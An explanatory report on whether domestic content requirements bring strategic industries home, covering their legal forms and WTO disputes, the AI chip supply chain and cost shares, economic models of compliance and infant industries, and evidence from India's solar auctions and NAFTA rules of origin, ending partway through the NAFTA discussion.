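# Do domestic content requirements bring strategic industries home? The evidence, and what it predicts for AI chips

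## What domestic content rules are, and how AI chips are made

A domestic content requirement, or content rule, sets the minimum share of domestic inputs a product must contain before firms may sell it, or before the state will buy it, subsidise it, approve it or exempt it from a tariff. Governments use content rules for onshoring, which means moving production into their own country. The practice dates from 1948, when Australia limited the imported parts that British carmakers could fit in their Australian plants and offered cheaper finance to firms with more Australian value in their cars (Ing and Grossman 2024, *Local Content Requirements*). Several Latin American governments did much the same for their car industries. Content rules lost favour in the 1980s, came back strongly after the 2008 financial crisis, and now cover semiconductors, including the processors that train and run AI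 models.

### The forms of a content rule

The simplest domestic content rule bars a firm from selling or operating unless it uses enough domestic content. Brazil, for example, required mobile operators to build their 4G networks with a minimum amount of local content. Many other rules penalise firms that fall short instead of barring them. From 2013 Indonesia penalised suppliers to its oil and gas industry whose goods fell short of a set percentage of domestic content, so each supplier could either switch to Indonesian inputs or keep using imported ones and pay the penalty.

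A rule of origin is a content rule inside a trade agreement. Members of a free-trade area charge each other low tariffs or none, so they must decide which goods count as coming from a member. Otherwise a car built almost entirely from Asian parts could reach the United States duty-free through Mexico. The North American trade agreement NAFTA set the threshold for cars at 62.5 per cent regional content, and its successor, the USMCA, raised it to 75 per cent. A carmaker can choose not to comply and pay the ordinary tariff instead, which for cars entering the United States was only 2.5 per cent when the threshold went up.

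Subsidies can carry the same kind of condition. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created tax credits for clean-power projects, with a bonus of 10 percentage points for those that have enough American content. To qualify, a project's structural steel and iron must all be American, and so must a share of its manufactured components, such as solar panels and turbine blades. That share was 40 per cent before 2025, rising to 55 per cent in 2027 (Galbraith and Wu 2026, *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*).

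A government can write domestic content rules into its own purchasing. The Build America, Buy America Act of 2021 requires American iron, steel, manufactured products and construction materials in infrastructure that the federal government helps to fund. India sorts its suppliers into two classes by local content and gives the higher class a 20 per cent margin of preference, according to *New Converts* (Angeles, 2026). Regulators can also attach such rules to permits, as China does by tying approval of new chip plants to their share of Chinese equipment.

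A tariff can also come with a tariff offset, which is relief a firm earns by producing or investing in the country that imposes the duty. In 2026 the United States began charging its metals duty on only the non-American content of qualifying goods from Canada and Mexico, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. An importer would thus owe duty on $6,000 of a $10,000 Mexican machine with $4,000 of American content. The US tariff on chips offers relief to firms that invest in the United States.

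All of these differ from a plain subsidy for building a plant, though people often confuse the two. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 mostly pays companies to build chip plants in the United States. Under the act, a plant that takes the money may still buy Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and chip buyers may still import chips. A plain subsidy uses taxpayers' money to lower the builder's costs, while a content rule applies to whoever uses the input, and that user bears any extra cost of the domestic version unless the government covers it. The Inflation Reduction Act contains both, since its ordinary credit is a plain subsidy and the bonus on top of it is a content rule.

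### Trade law, and why the rules spread anyway

That difference determines what is lawful. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade requires a country to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones once they have crossed the border, and a content rule treats them worse. The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures* covers voluntary rules too, because it applies to conditions "compliance with which is necessary to obtain an advantage". A third agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on the use of domestic over imported goods. Government purchasing has an exemption, which is one reason governments like to put content rules there. *The Legality of Local Content Measures under WTO Law*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, concludes that very few other content measures are lawful.

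In 2024, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the domestic content bonus in the Inflation Reduction Act. The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke WTO rules, but argued that it protected public morals from unfair Chinese practices. A WTO panel rejected that argument in January 2026, partly because the ordinary tax credit still rewarded projects built with Chinese steel. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026, but left the ordinary credit alone.

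The United States does not have to act on the ruling. In February it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of its members for years. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the 100th block, in September 2026. The appeal therefore suspends the ruling indefinitely. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) notes that the European Union's Industrial Accelerator Act uses the same design as the American bonus and already faces challenges at the WTO. WTO law still affects how governments word their content rules, but it does little to stop a large economy from adopting them.

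The number of rules has grown accordingly. Ing and Grossman cite fewer than 200 new measures between 2008 and 2013 and more than 500 between 2014 and 2020. By December 2025, Global Trade Alert's *Activity Tracker* listed 3,259 incentives tied to local content, 1,714 cases of localisation in public purchasing, and 235 outright content requirements. These figures come from different selections of the data and do not form one trend. They are also a poor measure of effect, since a single decision by Brazil's development bank in 2015, to finance three wind parks, accounts for 57 entries. Still, the proportions suggest that governments strongly prefer paying for domestic content to requiring it.

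After 2008, governments usually adopted domestic content rules for the sake of jobs. More recently, their motives have been mainly economic security and retaliation. Angeles counts 633 discriminatory purchasing measures between 2017 and 2025, 58 per cent of them in the last four years. Governments that had long argued for open procurement have begun adopting them too. Canada, which adopted a Buy Canadian policy in response to American tariffs, accounted for 28 per cent of the 2025 measures.

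### How an AI chip comes together

An AI chip passes through more countries than a car does, and at several steps only one to three firms can do the work.

Making an AI chip starts with design. Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the AI chips used outside China. None of them runs its own chip factory, so they buy the parts and manufacturing from others. The research group Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for these four companies' chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

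Chip factories depend on specialised machines and materials. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the remaining equipment, which deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Japanese firms lead in blank silicon wafers and in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography.

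In the next step, fabrication, a foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others) builds up the circuits on a wafer and cuts it into separate processors, called dies. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest size the machines can print. A wafer costs roughly $17,000 by Epoch AI's estimate and has room for some 60 dies of that size, of which about 60 per cent work, so the two dies in a B200 cost around $900.

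Taiwan's TSMC dominates this step. It took a record 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which uses figures from the same consultancy. These shares cover all chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share at the leading edge, the most advanced processes in volume production. TSMC has plants in Arizona and Japan, but most of its leading-edge output still comes from Taiwan.

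High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips, sits beside the dies and feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Although Micron is an American company, it has made most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

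Supply is also tightest for memory. SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, and *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) describes long-term agreements with 14 major customers. On the company's October earnings call, managers said that demand was more than twice what they could supply and that their capacity was effectively sold out for the three years to 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, in Chinese).

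Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory stacks into one module. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips too, mainly in Taiwan, with a process called CoWoS that links the pieces through a layer of very fine wiring. Nvidia takes around two thirds of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. A failed package destroys the good dies and memory inside it, and Epoch AI estimates that between 65 and 95 per cent of B200 packages work.

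Contract manufacturers then mount the modules on boards and build them into servers and racks, with power supplies, cooling and network links. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron lead this work, with plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. This is the easiest step to move.

### What share of a chip is domestic?

The percentages in content rules are content shares, and the formula is simple:

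content share = domestic value ÷ total value

The difficulty is deciding what to count in the numerator and denominator of the domestic content share. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the logic dies cost $900, packaging $1,100 and losses from failed packages about $1,000. Memory costs roughly $2,900 (192 gigabytes at $15 each), which leaves about $500 for circuit boards, power parts, module assembly and testing. The finished chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

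Suppose a US plant makes the two dies and every other manufacturing step stays in Asia. How much of the chip is American?

| Method of counting | American portion | Content share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $900 of $6,400 | 14% |
| Number of main parts | 2 dies out of 10 (2 dies, 8 memory stacks) | 20% |
| Selling price of $35,000, Nvidia's margin included | $29,500 of $35,000 | 84% |
| Place of final assembly | none | 0% |

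Counting the American dies lost in failed packages as part of the American portion raises the first figure to about 18 per cent. If instead the dies come from Taiwan and only the module assembly happens in the United States, the American share is 100 per cent when counted by final assembly but at most 8 per cent when counted by manufacturing cost. The method a government picks therefore also determines which step firms will move, because a firm that decides to comply will look for the cheapest way to reach the required percentage.

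### Four measures of onshoring

The same ambiguity affects any judgment of whether a policy worked. Onshoring can mean that final assembly takes place in the country, that the country has more production capacity (the wafers or modules its plants can make in a year), that more of the product's value is added there, or that the country no longer depends on foreign inputs. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

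China's electronics exports are the standard example of a country assembling goods while adding little of their value. Chinese factories assemble a large part of the world's computers and phones, but Cai and Wang, in a chapter of Ing and Grossman's book, find that computers, communication equipment and electronic components had among the lowest domestic value-added shares of any Chinese export industry. The domestic shares for textiles and furniture were above 75 per cent.

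The American position in AI chips is close to the opposite. Even if every manufacturing step were abroad, Nvidia's margin would be about 82 per cent of the price of a $35,000 B200. Measured by value added, the industry would look American, though the United States would have no capacity to make the chips. A new foundry in Arizona adds capacity, but if its dies have to be shipped across the Pacific to be packaged with Korean memory, the country is no closer to making a whole chip by itself.

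Unlike the other measures, independence cannot be added up across parts. An AI chip needs every part, so the number a country could make alone is limited by the input it is least able to supply. A country that can produce all the dies it needs, a fifth of the packaging and none of the memory would have a content share of about 17 per cent by manufacturing cost, but it could make no AI chips if foreign supply stopped. Stockpiles could cover the gap for a while, but they are hard to build when the largest HBM maker's customers already want more than twice what it can supply.

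## What economic theory predicts

A content rule makes firms buy inputs they would otherwise pass over, usually because those inputs cost more. Suppose a foreign part costs $1, the equivalent domestic part costs $1.30, and a rule requires a firm to spend half its parts budget on domestic parts. Out of each dollar, 50 cents buys half a foreign part and the other 50 cents buys about 0.385 of a domestic one. The dollar buys 0.885 parts in all, so the average part costs $1.13 and the firm's parts bill rises by 13 per cent. For any cost premium p and required content share s (by value):

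cost per part = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ (1 + p)]

At a 75 per cent rule the formula gives $1.21, an increase of 21 per cent.

### A tax and a subsidy in one rule

Under the 50 per cent rule, a foreign part effectively costs the firm more than $1, because every dollar it spends abroad obliges it to spend another at home. A domestic part effectively costs less than $1.30, because buying one allows the firm to buy more of the cheaper foreign ones. The firm behaves as if both cost $1.13. It would make the same choices if the government taxed foreign parts at 13 per cent and spent the revenue on a 13 per cent subsidy for domestic parts. Under the 75 per cent rule, the implied tax is 21 per cent and the implied subsidy only 7 per cent, because a tax on a quarter of the spending has to fund a subsidy on the other three quarters.

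Grossman (1981), in *The Theory of Domestic Content Protection and Content Preference*, showed that a content rule is equivalent to a tax combined with a subsidy. The government chooses only the required percentage of domestic content, and the industry's technology determines the size of the tax and subsidy. The government therefore doesn't know what tax it has imposed unless it knows how much more domestic inputs cost than imported ones.

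Domestic parts makers gain from the switch away from imports, but the finished product becomes more expensive, so the firm sells fewer and needs fewer parts of every kind. Suppose parts are the firm's only cost, it passes the 13 per cent increase on to buyers, and each 1 per cent price increase cuts sales by about 2 per cent. Sales and final assembly work then both fall by 22 per cent. Head, Mayer and Melitz, in a chapter of Ing and Grossman's book, quote Grossman's result that a small increase in a content rule can either raise or lower the combined value added of parts makers and assemblers. A tariff on the finished product carries less of this risk because it increases demand for domestic assembly and the parts it uses.

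Mussa (1984), in *The Economics of Content Protection*, worked out when a stricter rule helps the parts makers alone, assuming that every firm complies. They gain as long as the price elasticity of demand for the finished product (the percentage of sales lost for each 1 per cent on the price) stays below

(1 − g) ÷ (s − g)

where g, in the simplest version of the model, is the domestic share that firms would choose without any rule. If firms would choose 40 per cent, the limit is 3 for a 60 per cent rule and 1.5 for an 80 per cent rule. A moderate rule will nearly always help parts makers, then, and a strict one can hurt them if buyers are sensitive to price.

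This effect is probably weak for AI chips at present. A 13 per cent rise in the B200's $6,400 manufacturing cost would add about $830, or 2.4 per cent of its $35,000 price.

Economists reach different conclusions about whether a content rule or a tariff on parts works better because they consider different targets. Mussa holds the ratio of domestic to foreign inputs fixed and prefers the content rule as a way of raising the domestic share. A tariff would have to raise the price of the foreign part to $1.30 before the firm bought any domestic ones, and the firm's customers would pay for that. Head, Mayer and Melitz call a tariff on parts the more efficient tool if the goal is to limit the quantity of imports.

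### Comply or pay

Suppose the firm may ignore the rule if it pays a penalty equal to 15 per cent of the parts bill. At a 50 per cent rule the firm complies, because 13 is less than 15. At a 75 per cent rule compliance would cost 21 per cent, so the firm pays the penalty and goes back to buying all its parts abroad. The stricter rule has cut its domestic content from 50 per cent to zero. For a penalty t, the strictest rule the firm will meet is

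s* = t(1 + p) ÷ [p(1 + t)]

which comes to 57 per cent here.

Products contain many parts, and the premium differs from part to part. Car seats nearly always come from near the assembly plant, as Head, Mayer and Melitz point out, while car electronics nearly all come from Asia. A firm that has to raise its domestic share switches the parts with the smallest premium to domestic suppliers first, so each further percentage point costs more than the last. As the government raises the requirement from zero, the firm changes nothing until the requirement exceeds the share it had already chosen. Its domestic share then rises with the requirement until complying costs more than the penalty, at which point the share drops back to its original level. A firm with a small enough premium complies even at 100 per cent.

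Firms stop complying at different levels of the requirement, so an industry's average domestic content rises and then falls as the requirement gets stricter. Take three firms of equal size with premiums of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, which all face the 15 per cent penalty and would all buy abroad if there were no rule. With a 30 per cent rule, every firm complies and average domestic content is 30 per cent. With a 50 per cent rule, the third firm drops out and the average is 33 per cent. With a 75 per cent rule, only the first firm complies and the average falls to 25 per cent. Head, Mayer and Melitz, who fitted a model of this kind to the North American car industry, call this hump-shaped relationship a Laffer curve, after the idea that raising a tax rate far enough reduces revenue.

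The effect of a penalty depends on both its rate and the sales it applies to. *Quantifying the Impacts of Local Content Requirements* (Ing and Zhang, 2023) models Indonesia's rule for oil and gas suppliers, which carries a 15 per cent fee. With its formula and parameters, a firm that would otherwise choose 30 per cent local content can meet a 40 per cent requirement for about 1 per cent extra cost, and a firm that would choose 10 per cent can do so for about 12 per cent. Both increases are below 15 per cent, but the fee applies only to sales to the oil and gas industry, while compliance raises the cost of everything the firm makes. An electronics maker starting from 30 per cent would need about 9 per cent of its sales to come from oil and gas for complying to be cheaper than paying the fee. The average in its sector is under 4 per cent.

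Ing and Zhang then simulated the rule's long-term targets on data for 21,078 manufacturers. The rule constrained 1,415 of them, of which 95 complied and 1,320 paid instead. The compliers raised their local content from 37 to 40 per cent on average and employed 8 per cent more people. Across the economy as a whole, though, the local share fell slightly, from 83.96 to 83.95 per cent, because the rule made domestic inputs slightly more expensive for everyone else.

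High margins have the opposite effect. A 15 per cent penalty on the full selling price of a $35,000 AI chip would be $5,250, or about 82 per cent of what the chip costs to make. A chip designer would accept a very large premium for domestic production to avoid that penalty, provided a domestic plant could make the chip. If none can, the designer must either pay the penalty, whatever the rate, or stop selling.

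### When there are few suppliers

The 30 per cent premium has stayed fixed until now, which is reasonable if many domestic suppliers compete. A lone domestic supplier can instead set its price by looking at the buyer's alternative. Beghin and Sumner (1991), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Australian Tobacco Domestic Content Policy*, give the most it can charge in Grossman's model, where the rule counts physical units:

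highest domestic price = foreign price + penalty per unit ÷ required share

With a foreign price of $1, a penalty of 15 cents and a 50 per cent rule, a domestic supplier could charge up to $1.30. Even one that could make the part for $1.05 might charge that much, and an outsider who measured the premium would blame high domestic costs for a markup the rule had caused.

Whether such a supplier sells more depends on how easily buyers can replace its product with an import. In Grossman's monopoly case the two inputs are perfect substitutes, and a stricter rule always reduces the use of the domestic one. Mussa allows for inputs that are harder to swap. If they are fairly close substitutes, imports had been holding the monopolist's price down, so it profits from a new rule by charging more and selling less. If they are poor substitutes, it profits by cutting its price and selling more, because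 a lower price reduces the domestic share by value and buyers must then take more units to comply.

When one domestic and one foreign supplier compete, a content rule may not raise the domestic supplier's profit. Krishna and Itoh (1988), in *Content Protection and Oligopolistic Interactions*, show that the rule makes the foreign firm want to match the domestic firm's price cuts as well as its increases. The domestic supplier can end up worse off, even if the rule requires no more domestic content than buyers were already using.

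Australian tobacco shows how a content requirement can transfer money to domestic suppliers without increasing production. Cigarette makers had to use at least 50 per cent Australian leaf. Three of them bargained every year with a state-sponsored growers' cartel and agreed to use 57 per cent, so the legal minimum did not bind. In Beghin and Sumner's model, such a rule does not change the amount of Australian leaf, but it raises the price because the growers can fall back on the rule if talks fail. The high share of Australian leaf could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the rule increased production.

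The assumption of many competing suppliers fits leading-edge chips poorly. These models also treat domestic and foreign suppliers as different companies, but TSMC is both, with plants in Arizona and Taiwan. A rule that favoured American-made dies could give much of the benefit to the firm that already dominates foreign supply.

### Infant industries and the learning curve

All of this takes costs as given, but producers get cheaper with practice, and the oldest respectable case for protection rests on that. Alexander Hamilton made it in 1791 and Friedrich List in the nineteenth century: a new industry may be unable to compete today and yet become competitive if it has time to learn. The learning curve puts numbers on this. If L is the learning rate,

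unit cost after n doublings of cumulative output = starting cost × (1 − L)^n

*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of electric-car batteries falls by 9.2 per cent each time a producer's cumulative output doubles. At that rate, a producer whose costs are 30 per cent above its rival's needs about 2.7 doublings to reach the rival's present cost (1.30 × 0.908^n = 1, so n = ln 1.30 ÷ −ln 0.908 ≈ 2.7). A firm that has made one million units so far would have to bring its total to about 6.6 million (2^n ≈ 6.6).

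The rival keeps producing in the meantime. If both learn at the same rate, only the difference in doublings counts, so the newcomer has to get 2.7 doublings ahead. A newcomer whose cumulative output doubles every year, against a rival whose output doubles every two years, needs about five and a half years. If both double at the same pace, the gap stays at 30 per cent however much the newcomer makes. (A small producer does have an advantage here, because doubling a small total is easier.)

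Protection can be unjustified even if the industry catches up. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) sets out the conditions that economists call the Mill–Bastable test. What one firm learns must spill over to other domestic firms, because a firm that keeps all the benefits has its own reason to accept early losses. The protection must be temporary, the industry must then survive without it, and the cumulative benefits must exceed the cumulative costs.

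To meet the last condition, the newcomer must become cheaper than its rival, unless buyers value having both products or the government values having the plant. If the rival's cost stays at $100 a unit, the newcomer's buyers pay about $55 million more than they would have paid for imports as its cumulative output grows from one million units to 6.6 million. At that point the two products cost the same, so buyers have recovered none of the extra money. If the newcomer keeps learning at 9.2 per cent, the savings repay the $55 million only once cumulative output reaches about 15 million units, or later if interest is counted.

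Where protection passes the test, Melitz finds that a production subsidy is the best tool if the government can adjust it freely. The subsidy should never exceed the gap between the industry's current cost and its long-run cost, and it should shrink to zero as learning ends. Governments are often slow to cut subsidies, however, and a quota then has the advantage that its protective effect fades by itself as domestic costs fall. The effect of a content rule with a fixed percentage fades in a somewhat similar way. When the premium falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the cost of meeting a 50 per cent rule falls from 13 per cent to under 5. Many governments, however, raise the percentage over time. Indonesia's target for high-grade drilling pipe started at 25 per cent in 2013 and reached 55 per cent for the period from 2021.

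Mussa also objects to content rules as a way to develop infant industries, because they encourage engineers to economise on imports when the industry will eventually have to compete on how well it uses domestic inputs. An assembler that finds a way to use fewer domestic parts falls below the minimum domestic share and has to make up the difference. Under the 50 per cent rule with a 30 per cent premium on domestic parts, saving $1 of domestic parts therefore lowers its costs by only 87 cents, while saving $1 of foreign parts lowers them by $1.13.

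### Does guaranteed demand draw investment?

Advocates of content rules tend to base their case on investment. American Compass (2023), a conservative think tank, argues in a policy brief that offshoring leads to more offshoring, because weak investment erodes domestic skills and suppliers. It proposes that the Commerce and Defense departments list critical goods, which firms could sell in the United States only if at least 50 per cent of their content, counting labour and inputs, was domestic. The brief argues that firms, knowing that demand for domestic production existed, would compete over how to meet it and so stay under pressure to innovate.

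Under an outright ban on non-compliant goods, a firm that wants to stay in the market can no longer pay to avoid complying. But the rule guarantees parts makers a percentage rather than a quantity, so they get half of whatever firms still sell at the higher price. If no domestic plant can supply the part yet, firms sell nothing until someone builds one, so a ban needs a phase-in at least as long as construction takes.

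A ban also works badly when there are few suppliers. In Beghin and Sumner's formula, the penalty limits the price a lone supplier can charge, and a ban removes that limit. Competition can hold down prices only if there are several suppliers, and some parts of an AI chip may have only one.

Timing is a harder problem, because investors want demand that lasts for the life of the plant, while the infant-industry argument depends on protection ending. Few investors will build a plant for a rule they expect to lapse in five years, but they have less reason to cut costs if they expect the rule to be permanent. A slow, scheduled phase-out might encourage some investment and some cost-cutting, if investors believed the government would keep to it.

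The advocates have a stronger case on scale. Mussa's model assumes that unit cost does not depend on how much a plant makes, which is a bad description of a chip plant, where most of the cost is buildings and machines. If guaranteed orders keep a plant full, the premium shrinks. American Compass also wants the United States to depend less on China, a benefit the models leave out. A government could reasonably add it to the benefits in Bastable's condition, but it would still have to check that the rule covers the inputs a cutoff would threaten.

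### What theory leaves to measurement

The direction of almost every prediction here depends on the cost premium, how easily firms can swap inputs, how sensitive buyers are to price, how many suppliers compete, how fast producers learn, and how much of that learning spills over. Theory gives no reason to expect any particular values for these factors. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare reviewed the research on industrial policy, trade and growth and found little evidence that countries gain from interventions that distort prices to capture such spillovers. Their review covers far more than content rules, so it supports caution about the infant-industry case but provides little evidence about any particular rule.

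The cost premium matters most for whether a firm complies at all. With the penalty held at 15 per cent of the parts bill, the strictest rule a firm will meet varies widely:

| Cost premium of domestic parts | Strictest rule the firm will meet |
|---|---|
| 15% | 100% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 100% | 26% |

A government that believes the premium is 20 per cent might set a 75 per cent rule and expect every firm to comply, but if the true premium is 30 per cent, no firm will.

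## Comparing purchases with and without a content rule

The cleanest way to measure a content rule's cost premium is to compare two purchases that differ only in whether the rule applied. Governments rarely make both kinds of purchase at the same time, but India did between 2014 and 2017, when it auctioned contracts to build solar farms and sell their power to state-owned companies. Some auctions required the winners to use only solar cells and panels made in India, while others in the same period let them buy from anywhere.

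### India's solar auctions

*The short-term costs of local content requirements in the Indian solar auctions* (Probst et al., 2020) compares 277 bids by 85 firms in 28 of these auctions. The lowest bids won, so the extra cost of Indian panels should show up in the price firms bid per kilowatt-hour. But firms chose which auctions to enter, so the bids are hard to compare. Indian companies with their own panel factories tended to enter the auctions under the rule, and 59 of the 85 firms never entered one. If the firms that did were also less experienced, they might have bid high with or without the rule.

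The study handles this in two steps, using a Heckman selection model. It first estimates how likely each firm was to bid under the rule, given its size, its ownership, and whether it made panels, had energy as its main business or had bid in an earlier round of the programme. It then estimates how the price of each bid depends on the rule, that likelihood, the year, the amount of competition, the sunshine in the state, the company buying the power and the developer's past projects. The rule accounts for a price increase of 5.3 to 5.9 per cent across all bids and about 6 per cent among winning bids.

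The premium on the panels themselves has to be inferred from the 6 per cent difference in bids. Panels made up 42 per cent of the investment in an Indian solar farm, so if they were the only reason the bids differed, Indian panels must have cost about 14 per cent more than imported ones (6 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 14). If banks also charged more to finance a farm with lesser-known panels, the premium was smaller. The 14 per cent is also a difference in prices, so some of it may be a markup that Indian panel makers could charge because the rule kept foreign rivals out.

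The Indian government covered the gap between the price of solar power and what utilities normally paid, so taxpayers bore the rule's cost. Probst and colleagues estimate that cost at $69 million to $88 million per gigawatt over the life of the farms, or $55 million to $70 million for the 0.8 gigawatts under the rule. Developers built 97 per cent of the projects both with and without the rule, but the study did not check whether farms under the rule took longer to finish or produced less power.

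India got little in return in those years. The price of Indian panels fell by about 60 per cent between 2014 and 2018, but so did the price of imported ones, so the gap stayed at about 14 per cent. This is what the learning curve predicts when both sides learn at the same speed. Bids in the last round of 2017 were similar with and without the rule, but probably not because Indian panels had caught up. The auction under the rule was almost twice as large that year, let developers pick sites anywhere in the country, and had a single winner.

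Indian factories made 0.8 gigawatts of panels in 2018, up from 0.2 in 2014. That increase would be hard to explain without the rule, because Indian panels could not compete on price. But imports rose from 1.3 to 9.3 gigawatts over the same period, so the Indian share of supply fell from about 13 per cent to 8. Exports did not grow. Indian inventors filed many more solar patents, but the rise had begun before the rule, and over 70 per cent of their patents were for the panel, electronics and storage rather than the cell.

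The 6 and 14 per cent figures measure the cost of buying a modest quantity from existing factories, not the cost of a rule that demands more than domestic plants can make. The rule covered 0.8 gigawatts over four years, which existing Indian factories could supply. Had it covered the whole market in 2018, those factories could have met less than a tenth of demand, and developers would have had to pay far more or wait for new plants.

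### Did the winners become better firms?

A content rule might still be worthwhile if firms learned from it. In *Can local content requirements in solar auctions promote domestic innovation and production?*, Münch and Scheifele (2022) used the same overlap between the two kinds of auction to study firms rather than bids. They matched firms that had entered auctions under the rule with similar firms that had not, and compared how much each group's patents and sales changed. Neither entering nor winning these auctions made a difference to patents or sales up to three years after the rule ended.

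Their conference paper, *The impact of local content requirements on domestic innovation*, examines the patents of 113 firms in 41 auctions. It matches firms on whether they were Indian, whether they manufactured anything, whether they had bid in the first phase of the programme and how many non-solar patents they already had. Firms that entered auctions under the rule held more solar patents than the others, but they had also held more before the rule. Their solar patent total then rose by 8, against 15 for the comparison group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

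This result is weaker than it sounds, because the test could only have detected a gain of at least 1.38 patents per firm. Going by studies from Europe and the United States, $1 million of research spending yields roughly 0.5 to 1.3 patents, and the additional demand from the Indian rule was worth much less than $1 million to a typical firm. The sample also includes only bidders, so if a developer bought its panels from an Indian factory that never bid, the data would miss anything the factory learned.

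Münch and Scheifele suggest that the rule was too small, too brief and too lenient to change what firms did. The auctions under the rule attracted fewer bidders and set lower quality standards. Firms were protected from foreign rivals and faced little pressure from domestic ones, which is roughly the opposite of what a government would want if it wanted them to learn.

### India since 2017

India dropped the rule in December 2017 after losing a WTO case. It then planned a similar rule for 12 gigawatts of power that public bodies would buy, relying on the exemption for government purchasing. In March 2020 it added Production Linked Incentives, which pay firms according to what they make and sell in India. In *India's Industrial Policies*, Pradhan describes how India combined these payments with tariffs and content rules.

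India then built many more panel factories. Its capacity rose from 2.3 gigawatts of panels a year in 2014 to about 225 by October 2026, according to the official factsheet behind IANS's *India's solar manufacturing capacity surges nearly 100-fold to 225 GW since 2014* (2026). The consultancy Mercom's June figure was higher, at 261.7 gigawatts, as Gupta (2026) reports in *India adds 50.6 GW of solar module and 9.7 GW of cell*.

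India can make far fewer solar cells than panels. Panels are assembled from cells, which are cut from silicon wafers, which are made from purified polysilicon. Mercom counted only 36.6 gigawatts of cell capacity in June, and the government's figure in November was about 45, according to IANS's *India's solar module manufacturing capacity crosses 200 GW* (2026). India still relies heavily on imports, above all from China, for wafers, polysilicon and the machines that make them, as Das explains in *India's solar PV manufacturing capacity hits 100 GW*. A December 2026 study by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, reached much the same conclusion, which Down To Earth's *What is India's solar manufacturing ecosystem?* summarizes as a manufacturing base that gets weaker further up the supply chain.

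The panel factories also run at only 35 to 40 per cent of capacity, and Ojha (2026), in *India's solar module overcapacity to persist through 2030 as capacity reaches 233GW*, expects the glut to last. At that rate they make about 80 to 95 gigawatts of panels a year, and Indian cell plants running at full capacity could supply cells for only about half of them. Protection drew so many companies into panel making that most of their capacity is unused, so they lack the full order books that advocates of guaranteed demand say bring unit costs down.

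It is hard to say which policy did this, because tariffs, content rules and a fast-growing market all encouraged domestic production at once. The production payments probably weren't the main cause. Of the 116 gigawatts of panel capacity that the government think tank NITI Aayog examined, projects in the payment scheme contributed about 24, according to IANS's *India's solar module capacity jumps 15-fold to 116 GW on PLI push* (2026). Firms built the other roughly four fifths without the payments, which fits the view of LSE (2026) that India spends little from its budget and relies more on state demand and import barriers to make factories profitable. The auctions no longer offer a clean comparison, because tariffs raise the price of imported panels even for purchases outside the content rule. Those purchases no longer show the world price, so the 14 per cent premium can't be updated in the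 same way.

By the four measures of onshoring, India has done very well on assembly and panel capacity but poorly on independence. If Chinese wafers stopped arriving, most of the 225 gigawatts of capacity would be of little use.

### Inputs to North American factories

The Indian rule was too small and short-lived to show how firms change what they buy under a lasting requirement. NAFTA's rules of origin took effect in January 1994 and applied to thousands of products. In *From Final Goods to Inputs*, Conconi, Puccio and colleagues (2018) measured how those rules affected Mexican purchases of parts and materials.

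Most NAFTA rules listed the inputs that a manufacturer had to buy within the region for its product to cross the border duty-free, rather than setting a percentage. Cotton trousers, for example, qualified only if their fabric and yarn came from North America. In 2001 one Mexican trouser maker lost its duty-free status for using cotton yarn from the Philippines and had to pay tariffs of 9.2 per cent in the United States and 17.5 per cent in Canada. A Mexican firm that did not want to export to either country could ignore the rules.

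Conconi and colleagues coded the whole rulebook, more than 700,000 pairs of a final product and a restricted input, and split the rules into three groups. Some were irrelevant because the final product already entered the United States and Canada duty-free, so manufacturers gained nothing by complying. Others were flexible because a manufacturer could instead show that enough of the product's value came from the region. The rest, about 287,000, were strict, meaning the manufacturer had to buy that input in the region or pay the tariff.

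The comparison has three layers. The first is time, since the study looks at how much Mexican imports of each input grew between 1991 and 2003. The second is between inputs that many strict rules covered and inputs that few did. The third is between suppliers outside NAFTA, whom the rules hurt, and suppliers in the United States and Canada, whom they didn't. In simplified form, for each input and each outside country, the study estimates

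growth of imports from that country − growth of imports from NAFTA partners = a × (log of the number of strict rules on the input) + b × (tariff advantage of NAFTA partners) + (a constant for the country)

If Mexican factories needed more of some input for reasons unrelated to the rules, imports from both sources should have grown, and the subtraction on the left cancels out that growth.

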